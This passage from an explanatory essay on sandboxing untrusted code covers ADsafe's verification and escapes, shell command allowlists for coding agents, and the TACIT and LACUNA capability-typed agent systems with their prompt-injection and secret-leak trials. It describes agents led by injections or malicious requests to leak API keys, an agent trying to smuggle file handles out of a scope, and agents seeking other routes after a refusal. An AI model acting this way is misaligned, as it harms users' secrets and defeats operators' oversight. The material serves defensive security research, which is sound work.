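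The theorem thus proves the claims about new code and page references for the corrected version of ADsafe. The researchers could not prove that a widget stays within its own part of the page. That property depends partly on JSLint's check of the widget's HTML, which requires every element's identifier to begin with the widget's own. It also depends on a test that stops a widget from moving up from its outermost element to the rest of the page, and the type system may not be able to express that test. The claim that widgets cannot communicate was false.

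### The faults and the assumptions behind them

Some of the errors the type-checker reported were in correct code that it could not verify. The researchers resolved these with small changes to the library, such as adding seven redundant name checks. Other errors were real faults in the published system, and Crockford fixed them all.

JSLint rejected private names in ordinary notation but accepted them inside quotation marks. The library identified a Bunch by its private field, so a widget could use the quoted name to make an object that the library treated as a Bunch. The researchers found this fault when they compared JSLint's results with the type `Widget`. The fault broke the whole sandbox, although the library's code behaved as its author intended.

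Many library functions assumed that their arguments were text. If an argument was an object, JavaScript converted it to text once for the safety test and again when the function used it, so the function could use different text from what it had tested. Crockford added a check that an argument is text, which 18 functions now call.

A function for reading an element's style did not check which property a widget requested. A widget could use it to obtain an object that all style objects on the page share, and then interfere with other widgets or the page itself. After fixing this fault, Crockford pointed out that widgets could still communicate because they can all use the same built-in functions, and a JavaScript function is an object to which a program can attach data. He therefore withdrew the claim that widgets cannot communicate.

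When Crockford announced ADsafe, he promised a plate of shrimp to anyone whose malicious widget passed the checker. He later bought two of the researchers all seven shrimp dishes at a restaurant.

Politz and colleagues also ran the type-checker on older code in which other researchers had already found sandbox escapes, and it reported a type error in each case. This is better evidence for the method than the new faults alone, because Politz and colleagues did not choose those cases.

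The proof still relies on several unproved assumptions. According to the 2014 paper, the type-checker could not handle eleven lines of the library, including the function that checks whether a property name is on the denylist. The researchers declared the function's type and trusted that the code matched it, so the test behind every computed access is part of the trusted base. They also wrote about 500 lines of types for the browser's functions by hand, based on what they and others knew to be dangerous.

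The claim that everything JSLint accepts has the type `Widget` rests on tests, which the researchers ran on ADsafe's sample widgets and a set of bad widgets of their own. An operator could avoid relying on these tests by using the type-checker instead of JSLint. The type-checker would also accept more harmless widgets, because JSLint rejects code for poor style, including bad indentation.

### When the host page weakens the sandbox

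The proof also assumes that the page has not added to the built-in prototypes, but Finifter and colleagues had already found that popular websites often added to them.

If an object lacks a property that a program tries to read, JavaScript looks for it on the object's prototype, then on that prototype's prototype, and so on. All strings in a page share a prototype, so if the page adds a method to it, every string gains the method, including those in an advertisement. A denylist cannot contain the method's name, because the page's developers created the method after the checker's designers finished the list.

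To measure the problem, the researchers modified a browser to record which objects held references to which others. They first ran a test widget that created nearly every kind of object available to widgets, and marked everything it could reach as vetted. They then loaded a real page and looked for new references from vetted objects to unvetted ones. The test covered 90 of the 100 most visited websites in the United States in May 2009.

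Of the 90 sites, 53 (59%) exposed something new to a widget. On 33 (37%), the researchers could write a widget that passed ADsafe's checks but would take full control of the page. The sites weren't using ADsafe at the time, so these figures describe what would have happened if they had been. Both counts are lower bounds, because the researchers may have missed some references and some ways to exploit them. All but one of the sites that exposed more than 20 new properties were exploitable.

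The functions at fault were often ordinary. The website of *People* magazine had added a method that returns the last few characters of a text, or the whole text if it is short. It was written on the assumption that it would always be called on text. When code calls it in another way, `this` refers to `window`, and the method can return `window` to the caller. Twitter used a popular library written on the assumption that only the page's own developers would call its functions. Like Tymshare's compiler, which was correct until it received its licence, these functions were reasonable until the page ran third-party code.

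Finifter and colleagues' solution, Blancura, replaces the denylist with an allowlist. Every property name in a widget must begin with a prefix unique to that widget. Methods that the page adds lack this prefix, so the widget cannot name them. For each built-in method that widgets may use, Blancura's library adds a second name with the prefix. The change to ADsafe's checker took 43 lines. A small compiler adds the prefixes to existing widgets and leaves widgets that already have them unchanged, so an advertising network can check a widget by running the compiler and seeing whether the text changes.

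Blancura controls only names, so it does not prevent implicit calls. If a page replaces `toString` with an unsafe method, JavaScript may call the replacement even though the method's name never appears in the widget's code. Only one site in the study, Facebook, had replaced such a method, and its version was harmless. Hardened JavaScript deals with shared objects more directly by freezing them before any untrusted code runs.

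### Allowlists and denylists for shell commands

ADsafe's website no longer works, as wal.sh's *JavaScript Security* notes, but coding agents now use similar lists, made up of text patterns for shell commands. The agent's software refuses any command that matches a denylist. With an allowlist, it runs only matching commands and either refuses any others or asks the user about them.

A command's text is mostly a program's name and its arguments, but the command's effect also depends on what that program contains, which files it reads and which other programs it starts. The operator can find this out in advance for many simple programs, but an interpreter's effect depends on the code it receives.

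Suppose the operator of the invoice agent allows a command that runs a script to add up invoice totals, and the agent writes the script. The text of the command is the same whether the script adds numbers or copies the payroll, so a rule that accepts the command in one case also accepts it in the other. The operator could check the script too, but would then need a checker for the script's language, which would face all the difficulties that ADsafe faced.

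Many programs act as interpreters without looking like them. A build tool follows instructions in the project's files, and a test runner executes whatever code the tests contain. A coding agent can usually edit those files. If an allowlist lets it run the tests without asking for approval, the agent can run any code it can put in a test.

The other forms of indirect invocation have counterparts in the shell. The shell fills in variables and wildcards before it runs a command, so a program can receive names that do not appear in the command's text. Version-control tools can run scripts automatically at certain points, which amounts to an implicit call. A program that stores its own passwords can act as a deputy for an agent that has no passwords.

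ADsafe could at least put a library between the widget and the page, whereas a command rule puts nothing between the program and the operating system and has no further effect once the program has started.

Zhou and colleagues make two criticisms of command rules. First, the rules concern commands, but users think in terms of files and want to say that an agent may change anything in one directory. Users therefore end up approving long commands that are hard to understand. Second, a matcher must correctly handle every way of writing a command. They cite a fault reported in March 2026, in which a coding agent's matcher checked only part of some compound commands.

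Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that pattern rules check each command separately. An agent might read a secret in one step and send it to an outsider in a later one, and a rule could permit both steps because each is harmless alone. A command to send a message may be acceptable before the agent has read the secret and unacceptable afterwards, even if its text is the same. Asking the user does not solve this either, because people tire of frequent requests and tend to ignore them.

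Those who use command rules can reply that the rules were never meant to stop a determined attacker. A model that makes a mistake will usually write a destructive command in its ordinary form, which a denylist will catch. An allowlist also reduces approval requests, which may make users more attentive to the ones that remain.

The first part of this reply is reasonable, but it covers only accidents. It is weaker if an agent responds to a refusal by looking for another way to finish its task, which can happen without an attacker. The second part depends on the kind of list. Zhou and colleagues cite an argument by Aashish Kolluri and colleagues that deterministic defences can safely reduce the need for approvals, but that argument concerns sound defences. An allowlist of programs that only read permitted files and start nothing else could meet that standard. A denylist cannot, so software that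 runs any unlisted command without asking for approval removes human review from the cases that the list's author did not foresee. A denylist is more useful for deciding when to refuse a command or ask the user than for deciding when to run one.

### External programs as a gap in language guarantees

The same problem affects systems that check an agent's code much more thoroughly. A type-checker can establish what a Haskell or Scala program does within its own language, but if that program starts another, the second may be in any language, and the type-checker has not checked it.

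Odersky and colleagues acknowledge this limit in TACIT, their system for agents that write Scala. TACIT's types control which parts of the agent's code may start external programs, and an allowlist specifies which programs they may start. They write that once one of those programs is running, the guarantee "degrades to that of the underlying allowlist". For the guarantee that an operator wants, the trusted base B therefore includes every program on the list and every program that those programs can start in turn.

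They recommend allowing only specific safe commands. But one of their two examples is a build tool, and its safety depends on who can change the project's build files.

An operator can close the gap by giving the agent no way to start other programs. Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent working in a full programming language does not need a separate interpreter for its calculations. This is true of the invoice agent, which can add up the totals in Haskell, but not of a coding agent that has to run a project's tests, because the tests are external code.

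For such an agent, the operator can replace the general power to start programs with narrower functions. One function might show the recent changes to a project by running a fixed command, with no input from the agent. This works only for programs whose behaviour is known in advance. If the agent can edit a project's tests, it can change what they do even when a narrow function starts them, so something outside the language must limit their effects. Odersky and colleagues therefore advise operators to combine TACIT with a sandbox where security is critical.

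## Agents that must write code in a capability-safe language

Like command rules, a sandbox can permit two steps that together leak a secret. Suppose an agent has to summarise confidential contracts, and its model runs in another company's cloud. The agent needs to read the contracts and send text to the model, so a sandbox would not stop it from copying a contract into its next message.

Odersky and colleagues designed TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) to prevent leaks like this. The agent submits short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools one at a time, and the Scala compiler checks each program before it runs. Accepted programs can reach files, the network and other programs only through TACIT's library. Existing agents such as Claude Code can use TACIT without modification because it connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access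 to tools. As in other object-capability systems, a program can use a resource only if it holds a reference to that resource. Unlike E and Joe-E, Scala also records these references in types.

### Capture sets and pure functions

Capture checking, an experimental feature of the Scala 3 compiler, adds a *capture set* to a type. The set lists the capabilities that a value may use. If `f` is a file, a function that writes a piece of text to `f` has the type

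`String ->{f} Unit`.

With Scala's capture checking, a function of type `String ->{f} Unit` takes text, returns no useful value and may use the capability `f`. The braces contain the function's capture set, which is an upper bound, so the function might never use `f`. A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set and is called pure, while one of type `String => Unit` may use any capability. The compiler infers most capture sets, so programmers rarely have to write them.

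A function fits a required type if the type allows every capability that the function uses. *Classifying Capabilities* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parameter of type `() ->{net} Unit`, which accepts only functions that use no capability other than the network. The compiler rejects a function that reads a secret file and sends it, because that function also uses the file system.

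A program cannot hide a capability by storing a function under a new name. *System Capybara* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) describes a variable `sayHi` that holds a function that writes to a buffer. The variable's type lists the buffer, so the compiler treats any function that calls `sayHi` as one that may use the buffer.

TACIT relies on pure functions to protect confidential data. It puts the data in a wrapper of type `Classified`, which has an operation called `map` that applies a function to the content and wraps the result. `map` accepts only pure functions. If `secret` is a wrapped text, the compiler treats these two lines differently:

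```scala
secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)   // accepted
secret.map(s => f.write(s))      // rejected
```

The first function converts the text to capital letters and uses no capabilities. The second writes the text to a file, so its capture set contains `f`. The compiler rejects the second function with a message that `f` "cannot flow into capture set {}".

This check is conservative. The compiler would also reject a function that ignored the secret and wrote only the word "done" to the file. The capture set shows that the function may use `f`, but not what it would write.

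### Three properties and six restrictions

Odersky and colleagues identify three properties that a language needs for this method to work:

- *Capability safety*: a program cannot forge a capability, or make its types omit one that it holds.
- *Capability completeness*: every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, unless the system contains that effect at run time.
- *Local purity*: types can require one part of a program to use only certain capabilities, or none.

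`map` depends on capability safety, capability completeness and local purity. Without capability safety, an agent could pass off a function that writes to `f` as pure. Without capability completeness, a print statement might need no capability, so a pure function could print the secret. Without local purity, the operator could forbid effects only for the whole program, which would stop the agent from writing its report. Haskell's types also separate pure functions from those with effects, but the type `IO` does not record which resources an action uses.

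Full Scala lacks capability safety because it has features that can make the compiler lose track of a capability. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in *safe mode*, a safe subset of Scala with six restrictions. The official documentation, Scala's *Safe Mode*, explains the reasons for them:

| Restriction | What the forbidden code could do |
|---|---|
| No unchecked type casts or pattern matches | give a value a type that omits its capabilities |
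| No features from the module `caps.unsafe` | use capabilities without tracking |
| No `@unchecked` annotations | switch off checks that the compiler would otherwise make |
| No run-time reflection | find and call methods that the compiler did not check |
| Capture checking always on, including for changes to mutable data | hide an effect inside a function that looks pure |
| Global objects and functions only from code that is itself safe | cause an untracked effect through a library |

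The restriction on global code resembles Safe Haskell's rule for imports, and it has a similar exception. A library's author can mark code `@assumeSafe`, which lets an agent's program call it even if it uses forbidden features internally. The documentation's example is a cache that saves a function's results in a mutable table the compiler does not track. The cache is harmless if the table contains only earlier results and the function always gives the same result for the same argument. The author has to verify both conditions, because the compiler does not. Another annotation, `@rejectSafe`, hides parts of such a library from agents.

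Authors can also use `@assumeSafe` to add a run-time check before a dangerous operation. In the documentation's example, an agent cannot use the ordinary mail library but can call a wrapper that shows each email to the user and sends it only if the user agrees.

Safe mode allows exceptions, even though they can leak information. For instance, a function inside `map` could fail in a way that depends on the secret. Scala's designers considered it impractical to track every exception in types because so many operations can fail, including division and any use of memory. TACIT instead catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap as `Classified`. The compiler also prevents exceptions from containing capabilities.

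### Capabilities that cannot leave their block

An agent's program gets access to files by calling `requestFileSystem` with a directory and a block of code. The function gives the block a capability for that directory, runs it and returns its result. The capability is meant to work only inside the block. An agent might try to keep it for longer by returning a function that uses it:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
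  () => fs.access("secret.txt").read()
```

The inner function has the type `() ->{fs} String` because it reads a file through `fs`. The variable `later` is outside the block, where `fs` does not exist, so its type cannot include `fs`. The compiler also cannot leave `fs` out, because the function uses it, so the compiler rejects the program.

The same rule prevents a program from keeping the capability indirectly. Every file handle that a program obtains through `fs` has `fs` in its capture set, and so does any list of such handles. In one benchmark run, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from the block, and the compiler rejected the code. Miller's caretaker pattern withdraws access with a switch at run time, whereas here the compiler rejects any program that could still hold the capability when the block ends.

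The library checks each path at run time and refuses any path outside the directory; types do not determine which files the block may open. The agent names that directory in its own program, so the block structure does not limit which directories the agent can request. The library, which the operator can modify, or the operating system must set that limit. Similar functions give a block access to a list of network hosts or commands.

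### A classified document on its way to the user

Suppose the user asks for a summary of a contract in a directory that the operator has marked as classified. The agent's program reads the file and receives a value of type `Classified[String]`. The program could extract the text only by calling `reveal`, which requires a capability that the agent does not have.

The program cannot summarise the contract with ordinary code, so it calls `chat`, which sends the wrapped text to a separate model that the operator trusts with the contents, such as one on a local machine. The answer is also `Classified[String]`, so the program can save it to a classified file but cannot post it to a website.

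Finally, the program prints the summary. TACIT has two output channels. Text on the normal channel goes to the agent and becomes part of its cloud model's next input, while text on the secure channel goes only to the user's terminal. Both channels carry the same text for ordinary values, but for a classified value such as this summary, the user sees the actual text and the agent sees `Classified(****)`.

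The protection continues in later turns. If the user asks how long the summary is, the agent can write `summary.map(_.length)` and print the result. The user sees the number, while the agent again sees `Classified(****)`. The wrapped summary remains available between turns, but the agent can no longer use the capability for the directory because its block has ended.

The library's function types prevent a program from bypassing the wrapper inside `map`. Printing and `requestFileSystem` both require a capability for input and output, so a pure function can't use either. The library makes an exception for `chat`, which it treats as pure even though it sends data to a service. The types ensure that the agent passes no capabilities to `chat`, but the operator has to ensure that the service forgets each text before it receives the next prompt.

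The contract might also contain a prompt injection. The trusted model could follow it and write a misleading summary, but that model has no tools and its answer stays wrapped. Odersky and colleagues claim that any program a model writes under the influence of such text still has to pass the compiler's checks, but they do not claim to prevent the influence itself.

### What TACIT has to trust

TACIT treats the agent's model as a possible attacker, along with everything that the model writes and reads. Its trusted base contains:

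- the Scala compiler, including capture checking and safe mode
- the runtime that executes accepted programs
- TACIT's own library, including the wrapper and `chat`, which together come to about 1,000 lines
- the model that processes classified text
- the parts of Scala's standard library that safe mode assumes to be safe
- any other library that someone has marked `@assumeSafe`.

This base must withstand programs written to exploit unknown flaws, because Odersky and colleagues assume that the agent's model may cooperate fully with an attacker.

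People have already found errors in two parts of this base, one of which is the standard library's declared types. The class `Try` runs a piece of code and stores either its result or the exception it threw. The library declared the stored value pure because `Try` does not keep the code. Pham and colleagues point out that a program can later make `Try` throw the stored exception again. This uses the original code's capability to throw that exception, so the value was not pure. They corrected the type with a new notation that can select one kind of capability, such as those for exceptions, from a capture set. The mistake did not expose files, but it shows that a library's types can be wrong even when its developers consider them carefully.

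The other error was in the checker. In a thread on the Scala users' forum, *Capture leak when using varargs?*, a user described a function whose captures the compiler failed to track. A developer confirmed that the compiler would even have let the resulting function be declared pure, and the developers prepared a fix. Such errors matter for TACIT's wrapper because `map` is safe only if the compiler never mistakes a function with effects for a pure one.

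### The safety experiment

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a directory of secrets, which included API keys (passwords that programs use), a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 harmless tasks, such as listing a web application's functions or summarising a confidential incident report, and combined each with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. Some injections were simple notes in the project's files. Others imitated system messages, described the secrets as test data or supplied Scala code for reading them.

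Another 11 tasks were malicious requests from the user. Five asked for secrets directly, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator's emergency.

The researchers ran all 131 trials on two models, once with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text. They counted a trial as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model | Trials | Secure with wrapper | Secure without wrapper |
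|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious tasks | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | all 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious tasks | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | all 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

The agents could still do useful work with the wrapper. Claude completed 99.2% of the harmless tasks with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues warn that Claude's 83.3% may be an artefact of the test. Without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

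### What the trials show and what a proof would add

Eleven malicious tasks are too few for a precise estimate. If each attempt had a 20% chance of leaking a secret, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing no leaks in 11 attempts. Claude leaked secrets in two of the 11 tasks without the wrapper and in none with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. MiniMax leaked secrets in eight tasks without the wrapper and in none with it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 120 trials with injections also provide less evidence than 120 independent trials would, because they reuse the same 12 tasks and 10 attacks.

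Also, a trial tests the wrapper only if the model tries to leak something. Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in two of 131 trials and MiniMax in 11. In most of the other trials, the models probably attempted nothing that the compiler needed to stop. Agents did make some attempts with the wrapper in place. In one, the agent tried to print a GitHub key from inside `map`, and the compiler rejected the program.

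The attacks also targeted only the model. They tried to persuade it to reveal secrets, and none relied on an unknown fault in the compiler's capture checking. An attacker who found such a fault could exploit it every time, so the success rate of other attacks would not predict how often this one works. The trials are good evidence that TACIT works as intended against ordinary attempts to leak data, but they provide little evidence about whether its checker is sound.

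A soundness proof covers every program a checker accepts. *System Capybara* contains such a proof for a small model of Scala with capture checking. The proof treats a run as a sequence of events, each of which reads, writes, creates or frees a memory location. A capture set represents the locations a program may use and what it may do to each. Xu and colleagues prove that if a program passes the type-checker, its capture set authorises every event in every run. They proved this core result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. An earlier Lean proof, in *What's in the Box* (2025), established type soundness and scope safety for the simpler system that *System Capybara* extends.

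These proofs apply to simplified models of the language. The calculi in *System Capybara* have no classes or exceptions, and Xu and colleagues have not proved that the Scala compiler implements them correctly. Odersky and colleagues say that a further argument is needed to show that safe mode has the properties claimed for it. The proofs therefore support the design of capture checking, but an operator still relies on the compiler and everything marked `@assumeSafe` being correct. The forum thread describes the kind of error that can remain in an implementation even when the theory is correct.

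### Prompt injections from AgentDojo

Odersky and colleagues also adapted the four standard parts of AgentDojo, which cover banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high on 963 injections each, and one injection succeeded.

Here the wrapper mainly keeps hostile text away from the agent. Functions that read emails, messages, web pages or reviews return `Classified` values, so an injection in that text never reaches the agent's model. The agent can pass the text to a second model, but that model can only return text. But the published signatures of functions such as `sendMoney` include no capability, and the agent's instructions state that effects inside `map` happen immediately. The compiler may therefore have enforced purity less strictly here than in the experiment with secrets, and it is hard to say how much of the result is due to types.

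The one successful injection was in the travel part of AgentDojo. The user asked the agent to book a hotel whose reviews included the attacker's recommendation for a different hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the recommendation. AgentDojo counted this as a success for the attacker because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. Odersky and colleagues blame this scoring method, since the policy allowed the agent to show reviews to the user. They are right that the agent broke no rule, but the attacker's advertisement reached the user, and an operator who wanted to prevent that would need a different policy.

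The agents completed between 40% and 69% of the users' tasks, depending on the model and the part of the benchmark. Odersky and colleagues call this comparable to CaMeL, a defence that tracks data at run time. Most of the results are, but with o4-mini-high on office work, TACIT completed 52.9% of the tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4%.

### The effect on ordinary tasks

Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls to find out whether writing Scala makes agents less useful. They used τ²-bench, which tests agents in conversations with simulated customers of an airline and a shop. TACIT raised the share of solved tasks for all three models in both settings, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The largest gain was for gpt-oss-120b in the shop, from 53.3% to 57.0%.

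The researchers attribute the gains to clearer descriptions of the tools' results and to the compiler's error messages. The signatures published for this test include no capabilities. For example, a function that cancels a booking takes the booking's number as text and returns a `Reservation`. The test therefore shows that models can write typed Scala, but it gives less evidence of how well they handle capture sets.

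SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, tests that more directly because the agent has to use capabilities for files and commands. MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% of the bugs with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of about five bugs. Odersky and colleagues suggest that some shell habits are awkward to express through the library. They tested only one model on this benchmark.

On τ²-bench, only 0.32% to 7.93% of programs failed to compile at first, and those usually compiled after one or two more attempts. Common mistakes were unrelated to security, such as overlooking the special meaning of a dollar sign in some Scala strings. Once the compiler was running, checking a typical program took less than a second, far less time than the model needed to write it.

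An operator who adopts TACIT for a new kind of work also has to describe the available tools as Scala functions. The descriptions for the airline and the shop took a few hundred lines each, about as many as the JSON descriptions they replaced. Someone also has to decide which functions return classified data.

### LACUNA and typed gaps

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same checks to a different kind of agent. A programmer writes ordinary Scala but leaves gaps for a model to fill. Each gap is a call such as `agent[Int]("count the overdue invoices")`, which gives a task and the type of the result. When the program reaches the gap, the model writes code for it, and the compiler checks that code as if the programmer had written it there. If the code passes, it runs. Otherwise, the model receives the error messages and tries again. The generated code may contain further gaps,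 so an agent can divide a task into smaller ones.

The code in a gap can use only the variables and functions available at that point in the program, so these determine the agent's permissions. If a file is available in one part of the program and the network only in another, code generated in the first part can read the file but cannot send it. This restriction requires capture checking and safe mode. Zhao and colleagues advise treating generated code as ordinary untrusted code when safe mode is off, because it could then use reflection or start other programs.

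The compiler accepts or rejects all the code for a gap together. In one example, a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. It writes a line that subtracts 50 and then a line that returns a sentence. The compiler rejects the code because a sentence is not a number, so neither line runs and the balance stays at 100. A Python program that ran the same two lines and then checked the result would find the error only after the balance had changed.

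LACUNA also makes TACIT's wrapper more flexible. In TACIT, the agent must write the function for `map` without seeing the classified text. In LACUNA, that function can contain a gap, which a trusted local model fills with code after reading the text. The compiler still requires the code to be pure.

This flexibility came with a lower success rate on τ²-bench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That gap of 14 points, or about 55 tasks, is too large to call LACUNA's result on par with the reference agent, as Zhao and colleagues do. The results were closer with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, which solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls.

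Retries were also much more common than in TACIT. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs that DeepSeek wrote for the shop, and the model rewrote code about seven times per task. Gemini's rejection rate was 3.2% in the shop and 89% in the telecommunications setting, where most turns made no progress. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of DeepSeek's programs, and the model averaged 0.7 retries per question. Rejected code never runs, so these failures make tasks slower and more expensive but don't weaken the guarantee.

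The two papers' results on τ²-bench are hard to compare because the studies used different models and partly different tasks. Zhao and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning and ran each task once, while Odersky and colleagues averaged 10 runs. Still, LACUNA's results show that TACIT's small gains may not carry over to other systems that require typed code.

### Least authority is a choice

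Zhao and colleagues gave LACUNA's agents only the capabilities that each AgentDojo task required, and then ran the benchmark's prompt injections. Seven of 949 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 949 against o4-mini-high. LACUNA completed slightly more of the users' tasks than TACIT in seven of eight comparisons, but more injections succeeded against LACUNA.

An injection can succeed even when the type-checker works correctly. If a task requires the agent to send email, the operator must supply a capability for sending it, and an attacker may persuade the model to use that capability for a different message, which has the same type as the intended one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the programmer must supply the restriction to least authority (the fewest permissions the task needs), and that the type system "enforces it but does not infer it".

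An operator can therefore weaken the guarantee even when the compiler works correctly. If the program gives a gap access to the whole disk because that is convenient, generated code can use the whole disk. TACIT has the same limitation, since an operator decides which directories are classified. If the operator forgets to include a directory of contracts, the library returns the contracts as plain text and the compiler reports no error.

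### What both papers exclude

Neither system checks that an agent does its task correctly. An accepted program can contain a wrong calculation or cancel the wrong customer's booking. LACUNA asks the model to try again only if the compiler rejects its code, so a plausible wrong answer causes no retry. Zhao and colleagues hope to catch some of these errors with more precise types, such as one for whole numbers within a certain range, but their current system still needs tests or human review.

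Neither system's guarantees cover external commands. Odersky and colleagues also exclude timing channels, through which a program could reveal a secret by how long it takes to run.

LACUNA's types, like Safe Haskell's, do not limit time or memory use, and the code for a gap can keep creating new gaps. Zhao and colleagues therefore limit the recursion depth, the number of retries and the running time. Users have to choose these limits, and a limit that is too low can stop a long but legitimate task.

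## Policies that need checks while the program runs

TACIT and LACUNA enforce some limits, such as those on file paths and running time, only while a program runs. Better types could move a few of these checks into the compiler, but not all. The form of a policy determines whether it needs a check before the run, a check during it or a change to the program. Computer scientists worked out much of this theory long before language models could write programs.

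### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor watches a program as it runs and halts it if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and operating system file permissions work this way. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies such a monitor can enforce.

In this theory, a trace lists the events of one run in order, and a policy is a test on the set of all traces a program can produce. Three things limit the policies a monitor can enforce. It observes only one run, so the policy must accept or reject each trace without comparing it with others. It cannot see future events, so it cannot allow a forbidden beginning on the chance that a later event will make the trace acceptable. It must also act at a definite moment, so every forbidden trace must be recognisable as forbidden after finitely many steps.

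A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define the term formally. A set S of allowed infinite traces is a safety property if:

> Every trace t outside S has a finite beginning m such that no trace starting with m is in S.

A run that stops counts as a trace that repeats its last state forever. The beginning m contains the bad event, such as sending a file, and nothing later can undo it.

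Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot enforce "No program waits more than ten seconds for a resource", because time keeps passing after the program is halted. If the policy limits the program's steps instead of seconds, halting the program prevents the violation.

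The program must also be unable to interfere with the monitor, and the monitor's list of events must be complete. A system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the designer has to find them all. Indirect invocation causes a similar difficulty for checkers, but a monitor placed where messages leave the machine detects a message whatever name the program used for the function that sent it.

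Halting more runs than necessary never breaks a safety property. A monitor for a strict policy therefore also enforces any looser policy that the strict one implies, though it also stops some harmless runs.

### Static checks and rewriters

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with static checks, which accept or reject a program before it runs, and with rewriters, which change a program and then let the changed version run. Caja, for example, rewrote programs by replacing property reads with calls to its own function.

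A static check can enforce a policy exactly only if an algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program satisfies the policy. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a program always stops within 100 steps, because the program can read only a limited amount of input in that time and the checker can try every input it could read. To enforce an undecidable policy, a static check must also reject some programs that satisfy it.

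A monitor can enforce some undecidable policies exactly. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever overwrite the part of a disk that starts the computer, but a monitor can wait until the program is about to do so and then stop it. Hamlen and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a policy only if some procedure would eventually detect any violation. A monitor can also enforce any policy that a static check can, by running the check when the program loads.

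That comparison assumes that both methods have the same information. A compiler often discards types after checking them, so a monitor of the compiled program may lack facts that the type-checker had. A static check also rejects a program before it runs, whereas a monitor may halt it partway through a task and leave the operator to undo the steps already taken.

The 2006 paper also corrects the earlier theory, which had counted as enforceable some policies that no monitor can enforce. Some of these policies forbid the monitor's own response. For example, "the program never stops" is a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt programs would violate it by intervening. For other policies, the monitor acts too late. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to a second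 program, and then the first program uses it again. A monitor can detect this later use, but by then both programs have the resource.

Every program a rewriter produces must obey the policy. If the original program already obeyed it, the new one must also be equivalent to the original, which usually means that it gives the same outputs. For a policy that forbids calling `send_file`, a simple rewriter that replaces every such call with an instruction to stop meets both conditions.

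Rewriters can enforce some policies that monitors cannot. In an example by Hamlen and colleagues, a directory contains a file whose existence is secret, and a program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, and no procedure can do that for every program. A rewriter can change the operation that lists the directory so that it leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so the rewriter does not need to determine which kind of program it was given.

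### Three policies for an agent with a secret

Suppose an agent can read a secret, send messages and file a report. The three methods have different powers over three policies that an operator might want:

| Policy | Check before the run | Monitor that halts | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sending after reading the secret | conservatively | exactly | exactly |
| A report is eventually filed | conservatively | cannot enforce it | conservatively |
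| The output does not depend on the secret | conservatively | conservatively | exactly, if all output is public |

*No sending after reading the secret.* A monitor needs only two states for this policy, which is close to Schneider's own example. It starts in the state Clean and moves to Exposed when the program reads the secret. In Exposed it permits everything except sending. On a short trace it works like this:

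| Event | State before | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| read the price list | Clean | allow |
| send a question to a supplier | Clean | allow |
| read the secret | Clean | allow, and move to Exposed |
| write a private note | Exposed | allow |
| send "Done" | Exposed | halt the program |

The monitor halts a run only when it is about to break the policy. A rewriter can do the same by inserting the two states and the test into the program. A static check could reject every program in which some path leads from reading the secret to sending, but it would also reject harmless programs that never follow that path when run.

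The policy *a report is eventually filed* is a liveness property, meaning that any finite beginning of a run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. However long a program has run without filing a report, it might still file one at the next step. The policy is not a safety property, because no finite beginning proves a violation. A monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because a program halted before it files a report will never file one.

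A static check can enforce a policy that requires a later action, provided that plans are written in a restricted language. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks short plans that a model writes in a limited form of Python. It turns each plan into a finite set of states and possible steps, and a model checker (a program that searches all paths through such a structure) tests the plan against the policy. One policy for a security team requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The model checker rejects a plan that leaves a ticket open, and the model receives the offending path so that it can repair the plan. The check treats every loop as something that may repeat any number of times, so it can block harmless plans. It also shows only that the plan reaches the right call, so a tool that never returns could still prevent the required action.

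A rewriter could keep the programs that pass such a check and replace every other program with one that files a standard report. No rewriter can do this exactly for all programs while preserving each report's contents, for the same reason that no checker can accept an equivalent of every program that always stops.

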